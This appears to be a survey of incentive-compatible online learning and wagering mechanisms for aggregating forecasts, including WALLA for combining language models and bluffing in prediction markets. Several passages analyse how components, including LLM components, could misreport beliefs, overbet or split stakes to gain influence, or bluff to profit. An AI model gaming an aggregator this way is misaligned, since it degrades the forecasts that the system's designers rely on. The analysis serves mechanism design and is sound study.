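*Online Prediction with Selfish Experts* (Roughgarden and Schrijvers, 2017) assumes that each expert tries to maximize its expected weight in the next round, before the algorithm rescales the weights to sum to one. To choose a report, the expert needs to know only the update rule and its own belief. If the rule multiplies a weight by $f(p,y)$ after a report $p$ and an outcome $y$, the expert chooses the report with the highest expected $f$. Honest reporting is therefore optimal exactly when $f$ is a proper scoring rule. The same holds for a group of experts that tries to maximize its total weight.

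A common variant of Hedge replaces the exponential with its linear approximation, so that the multiplier is $1-\eta\ell$. With squared loss, an expert maximizes its expected weight under this variant by reporting its true belief. Mortazavi, Lin and Mehta (2024) note in *On the price of exact truthfulness in incentive-compatible online learning* that Hedge itself lacks this property. Its exponential multiplier is convex in the loss, which rewards risk. With a learning rate of 1, an expert that believes the probability is 0.6 gets the highest expected weight by reporting about 0.68. With a learning rate of 0.1, its best report is about 0.605, because the exponential is nearly linear over the smaller range of $\eta\ell$.

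The choice of loss matters much more. Under absolute loss, an expert always does best by rounding its belief to 0 or 1. Suppose one expert believes 0.49 and another believes 1. Together their beliefs clearly favor the event, but they report 0 and 1, which is a tie. This problem could also arise in practice, since the website FiveThirtyEight rated pollsters mainly by absolute error at the time.

Roughgarden and Schrijvers measure how much misreporting can increase the loss of algorithms that must answer 0 or 1. The standard algorithm's loss is at most about twice the best expert's when the experts are honest, but it can be four times the best expert's when they are selfish. In the bad case, two experts always contradict each other and the algorithm is wrong in every round. The expert that gave the same wrong answer actually held a belief close to 0.5, so its true loss in that round is only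 about 0.5. The better expert is wrong in at most half of the rounds, so its total loss is about a quarter of the algorithm's.

A designer could keep minimizing absolute loss as the goal and use a proper score only to update the weights. With the spherical score, a relative of the Brier score, the ratio is at most 3.41. But any strictly proper, symmetric score gives more weight to an expert that always reports 0.5 than to one that alternates between being completely right and completely wrong, even though both have the same absolute loss. An adversary can use this difference to mislead the algorithm.

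The harm from selfishness is clearer still for randomized algorithms. When experts are honest, the regret per round of these algorithms can shrink to zero, which corresponds to a ratio of 1. No algorithm in the broad class that Roughgarden and Schrijvers study can achieve this with selfish experts and absolute loss, whether or not it makes honest reporting optimal for the experts. Their best algorithm that does make it optimal has a ratio of 2.62.

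### Experts that want a larger share

An expert's influence depends on its share of the total weight, which is also its probability of being chosen if the algorithm follows one expert at random. It therefore gains nothing if every weight doubles. Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020) raise this objection in *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning*, whereas the results above suggest that, with squared loss, the linear variant of Hedge solves the problem without drawbacks. They assume that each expert wants the highest expected share in the next round, and they require honesty to be its best choice even if it knows the others' reports and the whole history.

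The linear variant fails this stricter test. Suppose three experts have equal weights and the learning rate is 0.5. Expert 1 believes an event has probability 0.5, and the other two report 0. If the event happens, the others lose half their weight, and an honest expert 1 ends up with 47% of the total. If it doesn't happen, they lose nothing, and expert 1 ends up with 30%. A gain in accuracy raises expert 1's share more when the others have lost weight, so its best report is slightly above its true belief, at about 0.53.

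Misreporting raises the component's expected share only slightly in this case, from 38.55% to 38.57%. With 999 rivals instead of two, the best report is about 0.67 and raises the expected share by about 1.6%.

### The weighted-score wagering mechanism

Freeman and colleagues fix this with a betting scheme from economics. In the *weighted-score wagering mechanism*, each participant submits a report and a wager. If the wagers $w_i$ sum to one and $\ell_i$ is participant $i$'s loss under a proper scoring rule, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, then participant $i$ receives

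$$\Gamma_i = w_i\Big(1-\ell_i+\sum_j w_j\ell_j\Big)$$

Participants with a loss below the wager-weighted average profit, and the others lose money. The payments always add up to the wagers, and no participant can lose more than its wager.

To turn this into a learning algorithm, Freeman and colleagues treat each expert's current share $\pi_i$ as its money. If every expert wagered its whole share, one bad round could be ruinous. An expert with a third of the weight and a loss of 1, when all the others had a loss of 0, would fall to a ninth, and after a second such round to about 1%. The algorithm therefore wagers only a fraction $\eta$ of each share and leaves the rest untouched. The result is the *weighted-score update*, or WSU:

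$$\pi_i \leftarrow \pi_i\Big(1-\eta\big(\ell_i-\sum_j\pi_j\ell_j\big)\Big)$$

For the three rain forecasters on the rainy day, the average loss is 0.27:

| Component | Loss | Share before | Share after, $\eta=1$ | Share after, $\eta=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.342 |
| B | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.337 |
| C | 0.64 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.321 |

The new shares sum to one, so the algorithm does not need to divide by a total that depends on the outcome. An expert's report affects its new share only through the term $-\eta\pi_i(1-\pi_i)\ell_i$. This term is linear in the expert's own loss, with the same slope whether or not it rains. The expert therefore maximizes its expected share by minimizing its expected loss, and because the loss is proper, it does so by reporting its belief.

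This argument assumes that the expert maximizes its expected share. An expert that maximizes the expected logarithm of its share would report honestly under the Kelly rule but could gain by misreporting under WSU. No single update makes honest reporting optimal for both kinds of expert, so the designer has to know what the components maximize.

The regret proof resembles the one for Kelly bettors. The best expert's share can never exceed 1, and it equals $1/K$ multiplied by one factor for each round, where $K$ is the number of experts. Taking logarithms and using $\ln(1-x)\ge -x-x^2$, which holds for $x\le\tfrac12$, gives

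$$R_T\le\frac{\ln K}{\eta}+\eta T$$

and the best choice of $\eta$ makes this $2\sqrt{T\ln K}$. For three experts and 100 rounds, the bound is 21, compared with 15 for Hedge. Because the experts are honest, it also limits the regret against their true beliefs. In the general case, honesty toward the next round thus costs at most a constant factor.

With squared loss, preventing misreporting may increase regret by more. If Hedge averages the experts' forecasts instead of picking one, its regret is a multiple of $\ln K$ that doesn't grow with the number of rounds. Freeman and colleagues have no comparable guarantee for an algorithm under which experts can't gain by misreporting.

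They tested their algorithms on forecasts from two seasons of a FiveThirtyEight contest on American football. Each season had 267 games and more than 15,000 participants, but only 302 people in the first season and 375 in the second forecast every game. The algorithms combined the forecasts of random groups of these people. WSU had almost the same regret as the linear variant of Hedge, and Hedge did better than both.

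This comparison measures the performance lost by using a rule that encourages honesty, but not the benefit of more honest reports, because every algorithm received the same forecasts. In practice, a rule that rewards misreporting would also change what people report. The forecasters were also competing for places on a public leaderboard, so even the recorded forecasts may differ from what they believed.

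### When the algorithm hears only one expert

Running every component in every round can take a lot of computation. With bandit feedback, the algorithm receives and scores a report only from the expert it picks. The standard technique divides the observed loss by the probability of having chosen that expert, which makes the estimate correct on average. But a loss of 0.5 from an expert with a 1% chance of selection then counts as 50, and a loss that large can make a WSU share negative.

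Freeman and colleagues prevent this with WSU-UX, an algorithm that sometimes chooses an expert uniformly at random. Experts that want a high chance of selection in the next round still gain nothing by misreporting, but the algorithm's regret bound grows like $T^{2/3}$. The standard algorithm, which doesn't have to keep experts honest, has regret that grows only like $\sqrt T$. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, the regret would be 10,000 for WSU-UX and 1,000 for the standard algorithm. In the football data, however, WSU-UX did only slightly worse.

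Mortazavi and colleagues showed that a tighter proof could not remove the larger bound. For any setting of the algorithm's two parameters, they construct a sequence of losses on which regret grows at least like $T^{2/3}$. In the difficult cases, the algorithm's estimates for the best expert are very noisy much of the time, although that expert still ends with the lowest total loss.

Their result left open whether some other honest algorithm could do better. Zimmert and Marinov (2024), in *Incentive-compatible Bandits*, found that a small correction to WSU-UX does. Their version multiplies the observed loss by $1-\eta/q$ before dividing it by the selection probability $q$. With $\eta=0.001$ and a 1% chance of selection, this lowers the loss by a tenth. A straight line approximates Hedge's exponential poorly when estimated losses are very large, and the correction makes up for most of the error.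 The expert's current report doesn't affect $q$, so the update is still linear in the loss and experts still do best by reporting honestly.

Regret then grows like $\sqrt{KT\ln K}$, the same rate as for the standard algorithm. Zimmert and Marinov also give an algorithm that keeps reports honest and whose regret grows only logarithmically when losses come from fixed distributions and one expert is clearly best. When experts optimize only for the next round, an algorithm can therefore make honest reporting exactly optimal with almost no increase in the growth rate of regret, even if it receives only one report at a time.

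### Choosing several experts at once

A system may consult five components instead of one. Running WSU with every possible group as a single expert is impractical, because 100 components form about 75 million groups of five. *No-Regret Online Prediction with Strategic Experts* (Sadeghi and Fazel, 2023) gives two practical methods for choosing $m$ of $K$ experts under squared loss, when each expert's goal is to be among those chosen in the next round.

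The first method, *Follow the Perturbed Leader*, adds random noise to each expert's total loss and picks the $m$ experts with the lowest totals. It guarantees only approximately honest reports, and only for some kinds of noise, including Laplace noise. Gaussian noise doesn't meet the condition the guarantee requires. Regret grows like $\sqrt{T\ln(K/m)}$ even when measured against true beliefs, and the bound on how far an expert would misreport shrinks as the number of rounds grows.

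That limit can be loose over short periods. In Sadeghi and Fazel's test, which chose five of 100 forecasters over 284 football games, their formula allows a misreport of up to 0.26. Over 10,000 rounds it would allow 0.04.

The second method runs $m$ copies of WSU, each of which picks one expert. No expert can gain by misreporting to it, but its regret bound is larger by a factor of about $\sqrt m$, or 2.2 when $m = 5$. Unlike the first method, it can also handle a goal in which a group does well if at least one member is accurate, so a second copy of a good expert adds little. For that goal, its regret is measured against a fixed fraction of the best group's performance, because finding the best group exactly is computationally hard. In the football test, the two methods had similar regret when the goal was average accuracy. Sadeghi and Fazel list as an open question whether an algorithm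 that gives experts no reason to misreport can match Hedge's much lower regret for squared loss.

### Experts that care about later rounds

For many components, the payoff would depend on more than the next round. Under WSU, each round's outcome changes every expert's share, and those shares determine the average against which the algorithm scores each expert in the next round. An expert that plans two rounds ahead can therefore gain by misreporting, although the gain was negligible in Freeman and colleagues' examples.

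The incentive is much stronger if one winner takes everything at the end. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a single event with a true probability of 0.5. Alice reports 0.5, Bob 0.9 and Charlie 0.1. Alice is the best forecaster, but she can't win, because Bob scores best if the event happens and Charlie scores best if it doesn't. She can raise her chance of winning from zero to one half by reporting 0 or 1. The winner of a 2017 basketball forecasting contest on Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, admitted to skewing predictions this way.

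An earlier remedy was a lottery that awards one point per event, with higher-scoring forecasters more likely to get it. The forecaster with the most points wins. This makes honesty optimal, but luck strongly affects who wins. For 100 forecasters, Frongillo and colleagues' improved bound requires about 440,000 events to pick, with 95% probability, a forecaster whose accuracy is within 0.1 of the best. If everyone were honest, choosing the forecaster with the highest total score would need at most about 1,500 events.

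Follow the Regularized Leader can keep experts' reports close to honest, though not exactly honest. It changes its weights only slightly after each event, and over such a small range an expert's weight is almost linear in its loss. With suitable regularizers, for any report more than a small distance from the expert's belief, some other report is strictly better whatever the rivals do. For Hedge, this distance shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt T$.

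The analysis assumes that experts have fixed beliefs and regard the events as independent, but they may try to maximize any combination of their chances of selection in later rounds. As long as they avoid reports that are always worse than an alternative, regret against their true beliefs grows like $\sqrt T$, the same rate as with honest experts. So a designer who already uses Hedge with a small learning rate and squared loss gets most of the benefit without changing anything.

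Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi (2025), in *No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts*, give the first algorithm that is exactly honest for such experts and has a proven no-regret guarantee. It turns the lottery into a form of Follow the Perturbed Leader. Before each round, it goes through all past rounds and does the following:

1. For each past round, it draws one expert at random.
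2. That expert gets a penalty point with probability $\tfrac12+\tfrac14\ell$, where $\ell$ is its loss in that round. The other experts get nothing.
3. The algorithm follows the expert with the fewest points, after a small random adjustment that breaks ties.

Drawing only one expert per round removes the distortion that gave experts a reason to misreport under the linear variant of Hedge. When an expert is drawn and may be penalized, none of its rivals can be penalized for the same event, so avoiding the penalty is worth the same to the expert whether or not the event happened. The chance of a penalty is linear in a proper loss, so honest reporting minimizes it, and having fewer penalty points is better for the expert at every later date.

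Exact honesty requires more noise, so regret grows like $\sqrt{TK}$, apart from a logarithmic factor, instead of $\sqrt{T\ln K}$. With 100 experts, the first expression is nearly five times as large as the second. Komiyama and colleagues suspect that every exactly honest algorithm for forward-looking experts must have a similar increase in regret, but they haven't proved it. A second version receives only one expert's report per round and has regret of about $T^{2/3}K^{1/3}$. It is the first no-regret algorithm for forward-looking experts in that setting, even counting algorithms that are only approximately honest.

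The guarantee also requires each expert to believe that outcomes and rivals' reports are independent from round to round. An expert that thought rain today made rain tomorrow more likely, or that expected rivals to react to its report, might still gain by misreporting. Components that repeatedly forecast the same changing quantity could easily have such beliefs.

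## Can language models learn how much to wager?

The algorithms that encourage experts to report honestly set each expert's weight using past results, before the next question arrives. A language model trained on medical texts therefore has as much influence over a question about contract law as over one about drug doses. Wagers, however, can vary from question to question. If each model stakes more when it predicts that it will do better than the others, the aggregator can use the stakes as weights without seeing anyone's private data. Luo and colleagues designed WALLA, short for "advantage-aligned wagering mechanisms for LLM aggregation", to do this.

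### Two faults in weighted-score wagering

In the weighted-score wagering mechanism, which WALLA modifies, a component with wager $w_i$ and score $s_i$ earns money by beating $b_{-i}$, the others' wager-weighted average score. If the others stake $W_{-i}$ out of a total of $W$, its net payoff is

$$w_i\,\frac{W_{-i}}{W}\,(s_i-b_{-i})$$

One fault is that the best wager is always either the maximum or nothing. If a component's own estimate puts its score above the others' average, its expected gain grows with its stake, so it should stake the maximum. Otherwise it should stake nothing. The wagers therefore don't show how large each component's estimated advantage is.

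The other fault is that a component may gain by misreporting its belief. Its score affects its payoff more when the others stake more, and the size of their stakes may carry information about the outcome. *An Axiomatic Characterization of Wagering Mechanisms* (Lambert, Langford and colleagues, 2014) gives an example with three bettors. The first knows nothing about an event, gives it a 50% chance and stakes 1. The second sometimes receives proof that the event won't happen, and stakes 10 when it does and nothing otherwise. The third always knows the outcome and stakes 10. The first bettor's score therefore counts slightly more in some of the cases where the event doesn't happen, so its best report is 42/85, or about 49.4%, rather than 50%.

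The distortion is small here and shrinks as more bettors take part. Lambert and colleagues trace it to budget balance, the requirement that all net payoffs sum to zero.

### A charge on the wager

WALLA gives up budget balance. It drops the factor that depends on the others' stakes and adds a charge on the component's own wager:

$$\pi_i = w_i\,(s_i-b_{-i}-c\,w_i)$$

Here $c$ is a positive number that the designer chooses. The term $b_{-i}$ is now any *leave-one-out baseline*, meaning a score computed only from the other components' reports and wagers.

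For any given wager, a component's report affects its payoff only through $w_i s_i$, its wager times its score. The report cannot change the baseline, even if the baseline is correlated with the outcome. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, the component therefore maximizes its expected payoff by reporting its belief, whatever the others do, even if it revised that belief after seeing their reports.

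The best wager follows from the charge. If the component expects an advantage of $A_i$ over the baseline, its expected payoff is $w_iA_i-c\,w_i^2$. The slope, $A_i-2c\,w_i$, is zero at

$$w_i=\frac{A_i}{2c}$$

If $A_i$ is negative, the payoff falls from the start, and the best wager is zero.

Suppose the rain forecasters A, B and C from the earlier example report 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, the score is 1 minus the Brier penalty, and $c=\tfrac12$. Suppose also that A and C stake equal amounts. If the chance of rain is 0.6, as B believes, the expected scores are 0.67 for A, 0.76 for B and 0.60 for C. B's expected score is 0.125 above the average of the other two, so B's best wager is 0.125 and its expected payoff is 0.0078.

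A and C can calculate their expected advantage from their own beliefs, as B did. Under the Brier score, this advantage is the average squared distance between a component's belief and the others' reports. If each component assumes that the other two stake equally, A expects an advantage of 0.29 and C expects 0.325. Both would stake more than twice as much as B, only because they disagree more with the others. A component that never doubts its belief always expects an advantage, so the theorem produces useful weights only if components learn when others are better informed.

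### Sure profits and improving rivals

Luo and colleagues propose two baselines. WALLA I averages the others' scores, while WALLA II averages their predictions and scores the result. For B, the WALLA II baseline is the score of a 0.55 forecast.

| B's advantage | WALLA I | WALLA II |
|---|---|---|
| Expected, from an honest report of 0.6 | 0.125 | 0.0025 |
| From a report of 0.55, rain or dry | 0.1225 | 0 |
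| Expected, if A changes its report to 0.6 | 0.08 | 0.04 |

The middle row shows a problem with WALLA I. Under the Brier score, the average of several forecasts scores better than those forecasts do on average. By reporting 0.55, B beats the baseline by 0.1225 whatever the weather, and with a wager of the same size it earns a sure profit of 0.0075. In *Removing Arbitrage from Wagering Mechanisms*, Chen, Devanur and colleagues found such opportunities in weighted-score wagering and worked out where they occur. Here, any report between 0.43 and 0.65 yields a sure profit if the wager is small enough.

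A component that knows nothing about the weather could collect this money, but it would have to guess the others' reports because everyone reports at the same time. A report equal to the others' average doesn't change the combined forecast, so the designer would pay for it without getting a better forecast.

WALLA II removes the sure profit but lacks *normality*, the property that a component's expected profit never rises when a rival adopts its belief. If A changes its report from 0.9 to B's forecast of 0.6, A becomes more accurate by B's belief. B's advantage then falls under WALLA I, but under WALLA II it rises from 0.0025 to 0.04 because A's error no longer cancels C's, so B would profit from passing its forecast to A.

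Chen and colleagues prove that this conflict is general. If payoffs change continuously with reports and nobody loses money when all reports agree, then any wagering mechanism with normality lets a participant make a sure profit whenever the others disagree. WALLA does not quite meet these conditions because components that agree still pay the charge, but the charge is negligible for small wagers.

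### The subsidy

Because the payoffs no longer balance, the designer may have to add money. With scores between 0 and 1, the loss on one question is at most $1/(4c)$, or 0.5 for $c=\tfrac12$, however many components take part. The worst case occurs when one component stakes 1 and is completely right, while its only rival stakes almost nothing and is completely wrong. Doubling $c$ halves both this limit and every best wager. The weights stay the same because they depend only on relative stakes, so the subsidy matters only when the components wager real money.

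WALLA's charge grows with the square of each wager, so a bettor can earn more by splitting its stake among several identities. Under weighted-score wagering, splitting gains nothing. Suppose a component expects an advantage of 0.2 over a pool that stakes far more than it does. Under one identity, it stakes 0.2 and expects to earn 0.02. Under two identities that each stake 0.2, it expects to earn almost 0.04 and has nearly twice the weight. A designer who creates all the components can prevent this, but an open platform would have to check who owns each one.

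### Training the wagers

In the experiments, each language model receives the question and any private context, and its output probabilities serve as its prediction. A small two-layer network converts the model's *hidden state*, the list of numbers in its last layer, into a wager between 0 and 1. Luo and colleagues froze the language models and trained only these small networks.

Independent evidence suggests that hidden states contain the information needed to set a wager. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) used a linear classifier to predict whether a model's code would pass the tests, based on the model's hidden state before it had written anything. The classifier scored 0.88 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.66 for a prediction based on prompt length.

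After each question, a component can compute its actual advantage from its own payoff $\pi_i$ and wager $w_i$, as $\pi_i/w_i+c\,w_i$, without seeing the other components' reports. The training target is the wager that would have been best in hindsight, which is this advantage divided by $2c$, or zero if the advantage was negative.

Replacing negative targets with zero raises wagers. Suppose a component's advantage is 0.3 on half of a group of similar questions and −0.3 on the other half. Its expected advantage is zero, so it should wager nothing. But with $c=\tfrac12$, its targets are 0.3 and 0, so the network learns to wager 0.15 and loses about 0.011 per question on average. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their training method pulls wagers toward zero only weakly, and say that this encourages continued participation.

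This may help explain why many components lost money, which they could have avoided by staking nothing. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, all four models had negative average payoffs, although the margin of error for two of them includes zero. On MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, two of the four lost money.

### Accuracy compared with routers and stacking

The four models were Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and two medical models, Aloe-8B and BioMistral-7B, all far smaller than the leading models of 2026. The main comparison is with stacking, in which one central network takes every model's hidden state as input and learns the weights. The experiments also included routers, which here choose among whole language models based on the question, before any of them answers. The table shows accuracy in percent.

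| Test | Equal weights | Best router | Stacking | WALLA I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA, four copies of Aloe, one with the relevant abstract | 71.7 | 87.5 | 87.8 | 87.0 |
| MedMCQA, four models | 76.5 | 81.7 | 82.7 | 81.2 |
| MMLU, four models | 85.2 | 86.9 | 87.1 | 86.8 |
| ARC-Challenge, four models trained to wager on MMLU | 87.4 | 90.6 | 90.4 | 89.9 |
| PubMedQA, four models, one with the relevant abstract | 76.5 | 79.1 | 84.8 | 82.1 |
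| The same, with an irrelevant abstract for another model | 74.6 | 77.9 | 84.4 | 81.2 |

WALLA I clearly beat equal weights but trailed stacking slightly in every row, by about three points in the last two. WALLA II performed about the same in these tests. Neither version beat Gemma alone on MMLU or ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. These results favor stacking when a designer can read every model's hidden state. WALLA is for cases where the models' owners won't share that information.

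Matching a router's performance is a modest achievement. *LLMRouterBench* (2026) compared routing methods on 21 datasets with 33 models and found that several recent ones, including commercial routers, don't reliably beat a simple baseline. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) reports that the best routers score a few points above the best single model and about 20 points below a perfect choice of model for each question. One reason may be that trained routers tend to keep choosing the same few models, a finding that *The Routing Plateau* (2026) cites from earlier work.

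The gap between WALLA and stacking also widens as the pool grows. In BayesX, a synthetic forecasting test, one copy of Gemma received evidence that usually moved the correct probability closer to 50%. Weighting models by confidence fails here because the informed copy is the least confident. With four copies, WALLA's combined forecast missed the correct probability by 9 percentage points on average, compared with 6 for stacking. With 12 copies, WALLA's error was 24 points and stacking's was 8. WALLA always gave the informed copy the highest wager, so its error probably grew because the small wagers of the 11 uninformed copies added up.

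### How well wagers rank the models

On a typical MedMCQA question, the wagers ranked about 62% of model pairs correctly, judged by their Brier scores. Weighting by each model's own confidence ranked 72% correctly, yet its combined accuracy was only 74.4%, lower than with equal weights. Easy questions explain much of the discrepancy. When every model is right, the most confident one has the best score, but the ranking hardly matters. On questions that at least one model got wrong, the wagers ranked 64% of pairs correctly and confidence ranked 60% correctly.

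With only Llama and Aloe in the pool, the wagers favored the better-scoring model on 38% of MMLU questions, and on 62% of the questions that at least one of the two got wrong. The wagers therefore contain a little information about which model to trust.

It is also unclear how well a trained wager network works on new kinds of questions. The networks trained on MMLU worked well on ARC-Challenge, but both are multiple-choice tests. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) cites evidence that classifiers trained on hidden states to detect truthful answers work on similar tasks and fail on very different ones.

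### Honesty and overbetting

None of these experiments tests whether components report honestly. The models' predictions came from frozen parameters, so no component could learn to misreport for a higher payoff. The theorem covers only a component that maximizes its expected payoff on the current question. The proof does not account for the effect of a component's report on its rivals' payoffs, from which they learn their later wagers.

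An even simpler option for a component that values influence is to stake more than the best wager. At twice the best wager, its expected payoff falls to zero, the same as staying out. B could therefore raise its wager from 0.125 to 0.25 and gain more influence over the forecast while still breaking even on average.

Overconfident components may overbet even without such a motive. Luo and colleagues recommend calibration, which adjusts a model's probabilities to match how often it is right. On MedMCQA, Gemma's confidence was off by 25 percentage points on average, and calibrating only Gemma halved its losses. Calibrating all four models raised accuracy in the last row of the table from 81.2% to 87.2%. Stacking reached 84.4%, but it combined the uncalibrated predictions.

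Luo and colleagues suggest that commercial models whose hidden states outsiders cannot read might estimate their own advantage from examples in their prompts. Such wagers would depend on how well models judge themselves. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that models were overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest ones. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) measured a gap of 12 percentage points between confidence and accuracy for even the best-calibrated model on questions from the exchange Kalshi.

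Language models are overconfident partly because they favor their own answers. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) found that six open models were up to 26% more confident in their own answers than in identical answers from a user. Presenting a model's answer as the user's reduced the overconfidence without retraining, and a wagering system could present answers this way before the model sets its stake.

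Overconfidence does less harm if it inflates every component's wagers by the same factor, because the weights then stay the same. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra estimate its chance of solving each of 100 open conjectures in geometry. Its estimates were far too high, but they tended to be higher for those it went on to solve. Different models, however, are unlikely to inflate their estimates by the same factor.

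Models can also stake the wrong amounts when they are underconfident. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026), four language-model agents bet on the tournament's matches. All four were underconfident about their favorites and mostly picked the same teams, yet their returns ranged from −18.1% to 10.3%, mainly because they differed in how much they staked and whether they considered the odds. Betting $100 on the bookmaker's favorite in every match earned $1,041, more than any of the agents earned.

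## How can components manipulate a market over time or through its decisions?

A market scoring rule rewards honesty from a component that trades once, but a component that trades twice can mislead another with its first trade, accept a loss on it, and earn more by correcting the price afterward. Components can also profit from sharing their reports, from later prices, or from the decision the system bases on the price.

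### A bluff in a market scoring rule

*Gaming Prediction Markets* (Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2010) studies bluffing with a two-coin game. Alice and Bob each see one fair coin that is hidden from the other. They trade in an LMSR with $b=1$ on whether both coins show heads, so the price opens at 0.25. Alice trades first, then Bob, then Alice again.

If Alice sees tails, she knows the event is impossible and can earn $\ln(1/0.75)=0.29$ by moving the price straight to 0. Suppose she instead raises it to 0.5, as an honest trader who saw heads would. Bob saw heads and trusts her, so he raises it to 0.99. Alice then moves it to 0.

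| Trade | Change in price | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0.25 to 0.5 | −0.41 |
| Bob | 0.5 to 0.99 | −3.91 |
| Alice | 0.99 to 0 | 4.61 |
| Total paid by the market maker | 0.25 to 0 | 0.29 |

Alice makes 4.20. If Bob has tails, he moves the price to 0 himself, and she loses 0.41. The bluff therefore earns 1.90 on average, compared with 0.29 for honesty. The market maker pays 0.29 in every case, so Alice's extra profit comes from Bob.

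Bob would be more careful if he expected bluffs. Chen and colleagues find an equilibrium for a version of the game in which Alice must make her first trade either honestly or as if she had heads. When she has tails, she bluffs a third of the time. If Bob has heads and Alice seems to have heads too, he raises the price only to 0.75. A bluff then earns Alice 0.29 on average, the same as an honest trade. She still benefits from Bob's doubts, because when she does have heads, he leaves part of the profit to her.

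| Alice's first trade | Alice's average profit | Bob's average profit |
|---|---|---|
| Always honest, and Bob trusts her | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| Bluffs a third of the time when she has tails | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| None | 0.35 | 0.22 |

Waiting is even better for Alice than bluffing. If she leaves the price alone, Bob's trade reveals his coin, and she can then use both coins to set the final price.

### Which evidence leads to early honesty

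Whether traders gain from bluffing or waiting depends on how their evidence is related. Evidence is called conditionally independent when the truth is already fixed and each trader has a separate noisy observation of it. For example, traders might be betting on whether a factory used good materials, with each knowing only whether their own item from a batch broke. Chen and colleagues prove that, with such evidence, the only equilibrium is for all traders to report honestly at their first opportunity.

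Suppose Alice and Bob each run a test that is right 80% of the time, their errors are independent, and the price opens at 0.5. Alice's test returns "yes", so her belief is 0.8. If she fakes a "no" by moving the price to 0.2, she expects to earn 0.83 less on that trade than if she had reported honestly. Bob then builds on her false report, and she earns only 0.56 on average by correcting the price he sets.

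In the other case, the pieces of evidence are independent and jointly determine the outcome, as with the two coins or the votes in an election. Honestly revealing evidence early is then not an equilibrium if anyone trades more than once. Gao, Zhang and Chen (2013), in *What You Jointly Know Determines How You Act*, prove that a trader whose last turn comes after another's instead waits until the other has finished before revealing anything. The proof requires every piece of evidence to be informative whatever the others turn out to be. The coin game does not quite meet this condition, because a single tails settles the question.

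*Informational Substitutes* (Chen and Waggoner, 2017) extends both results to a wider range of evidence. Two pieces of evidence are *substitutes* if each is worth less to a forecaster who already has the other, as with a barometer reading and a cloudy sky. They are *complements* if each is worth more, as with temperature and dew point, which predict rain well only when combined. Under a strict form of these definitions, traders with substitutes reveal everything immediately in every equilibrium, and traders with complements delay as long as possible. *The Structure of Signals* (2012) gives the intuition that traders with substitutes gain more from trading on a signal first than from waiting to combine it with others.

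*Computing Equilibria of Prediction Markets via Persuasion* (2020) studies a game in which Alice trades both before and after Bob. It shows that finding an equilibrium amounts to choosing how much Alice's first trade should reveal to Bob.

Systems that divide information among specialists may be prone to delay, because the specialists' evidence can be complementary. For example, one component might know a company's foreign sales and another the exchange rate. Pooling is especially valuable in such cases, but the theory predicts that the components will delay revealing what they know. Models that read the same document are more likely to have evidence that is substitutable. Chen and Waggoner show that designers cannot generally solve the problem by choosing a scoring rule that turns complementary evidence into substitutes.

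A designer can remove the incentive to bluff on a question by letting each component trade only once, because traders are honest on their last turn. The designer must also set the order of trading, since components with complementary evidence would otherwise choose to go last. However, early traders then can't revise their forecasts after seeing later ones.

These theorems assume that traders know how everyone's evidence is related and reason about it perfectly. Gao and colleagues cite a laboratory experiment by Jian and Sami in which people behaved as predicted when the order of trading was fixed and known in advance. The experiment doesn't show whether a component trained on its trading profit would learn to bluff. Learning to bluff would presumably require training that rewards total profit over several trades, and other components that respond to the price.

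### Whether the information comes out in the end

Delay matters less if the final price is right. *Information Aggregation in Dynamic Markets with Strategic Traders* (Ostrovsky, 2012) studies a fixed, finite group of traders who can trade infinitely many times before the market closes. It proves that for a large class of contracts, called *separable*, the price approaches the value the traders would calculate by pooling their information. This holds in every equilibrium, even if the traders bluff.

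A contract is separable if no prior probabilities can leave the traders all stuck at the same wrong price. They are stuck when they all expect the contract to be worth the current price, whatever evidence each has received, so nobody has a reason to trade even though their combined evidence would show that the price is wrong.

A contract that pays if the coins match is not separable, unlike one that pays if both coins show heads. Alice and Bob each see one coin, and each believes that the chance of a match is 0.5 whichever side it shows. The price can therefore stay at 0.5 forever, although together they know whether the coins match.

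The theorem doesn't establish how quickly the price approaches the right value, and a market inside a learning algorithm may allow only a few trades per question. Chen and colleagues show that when evidence is independent and always informative, no equilibrium reveals everything within a finite number of trades. Ostrovsky also leaves open whether his main models always have an equilibrium, though he proves that one exists in a version with a limited set of possible trades.

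To get evidence into the price sooner, Chen and colleagues propose shrinking the payoffs from later trades. If Alice's last trade in the coin game counted half as much as her first, waiting would earn her only 0.17 on average, less than the 0.22 from honesty. Some bluffing may remain, but for two traders with independent evidence, they prove that the average error in the price shrinks exponentially with the number of trades, at a rate that depends on how complementary the evidence is. Ostrovsky points out that an earlier version of this result gave no general conditions under which the rate is above zero. Shrinking later payoffs also weakens the reward for evidence that only becomes available late.

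### Can a manipulator make the market more accurate?

Some manipulators want a particular price for reasons outside the market and will lose money to get it. Robin Hanson and Ryan Oprea have argued that such manipulators can make prices more accurate. A manipulator who pushes the price away from the truth offers a profit to anyone who corrects it. If traders expect this, more of them enter the market and spend more on research, so the manipulator in effect subsidizes accurate forecasting.

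Suppose the chance of rain is 0.6 and a manipulator pushes the price from 0.6 to 0.9 in an LMSR with $b=1$. The manipulator loses 0.31 on average, and a trader who moves the price back gains the same amount. Chen and colleagues report that some attempts at manipulation in real and experimental markets have succeeded and others have failed.

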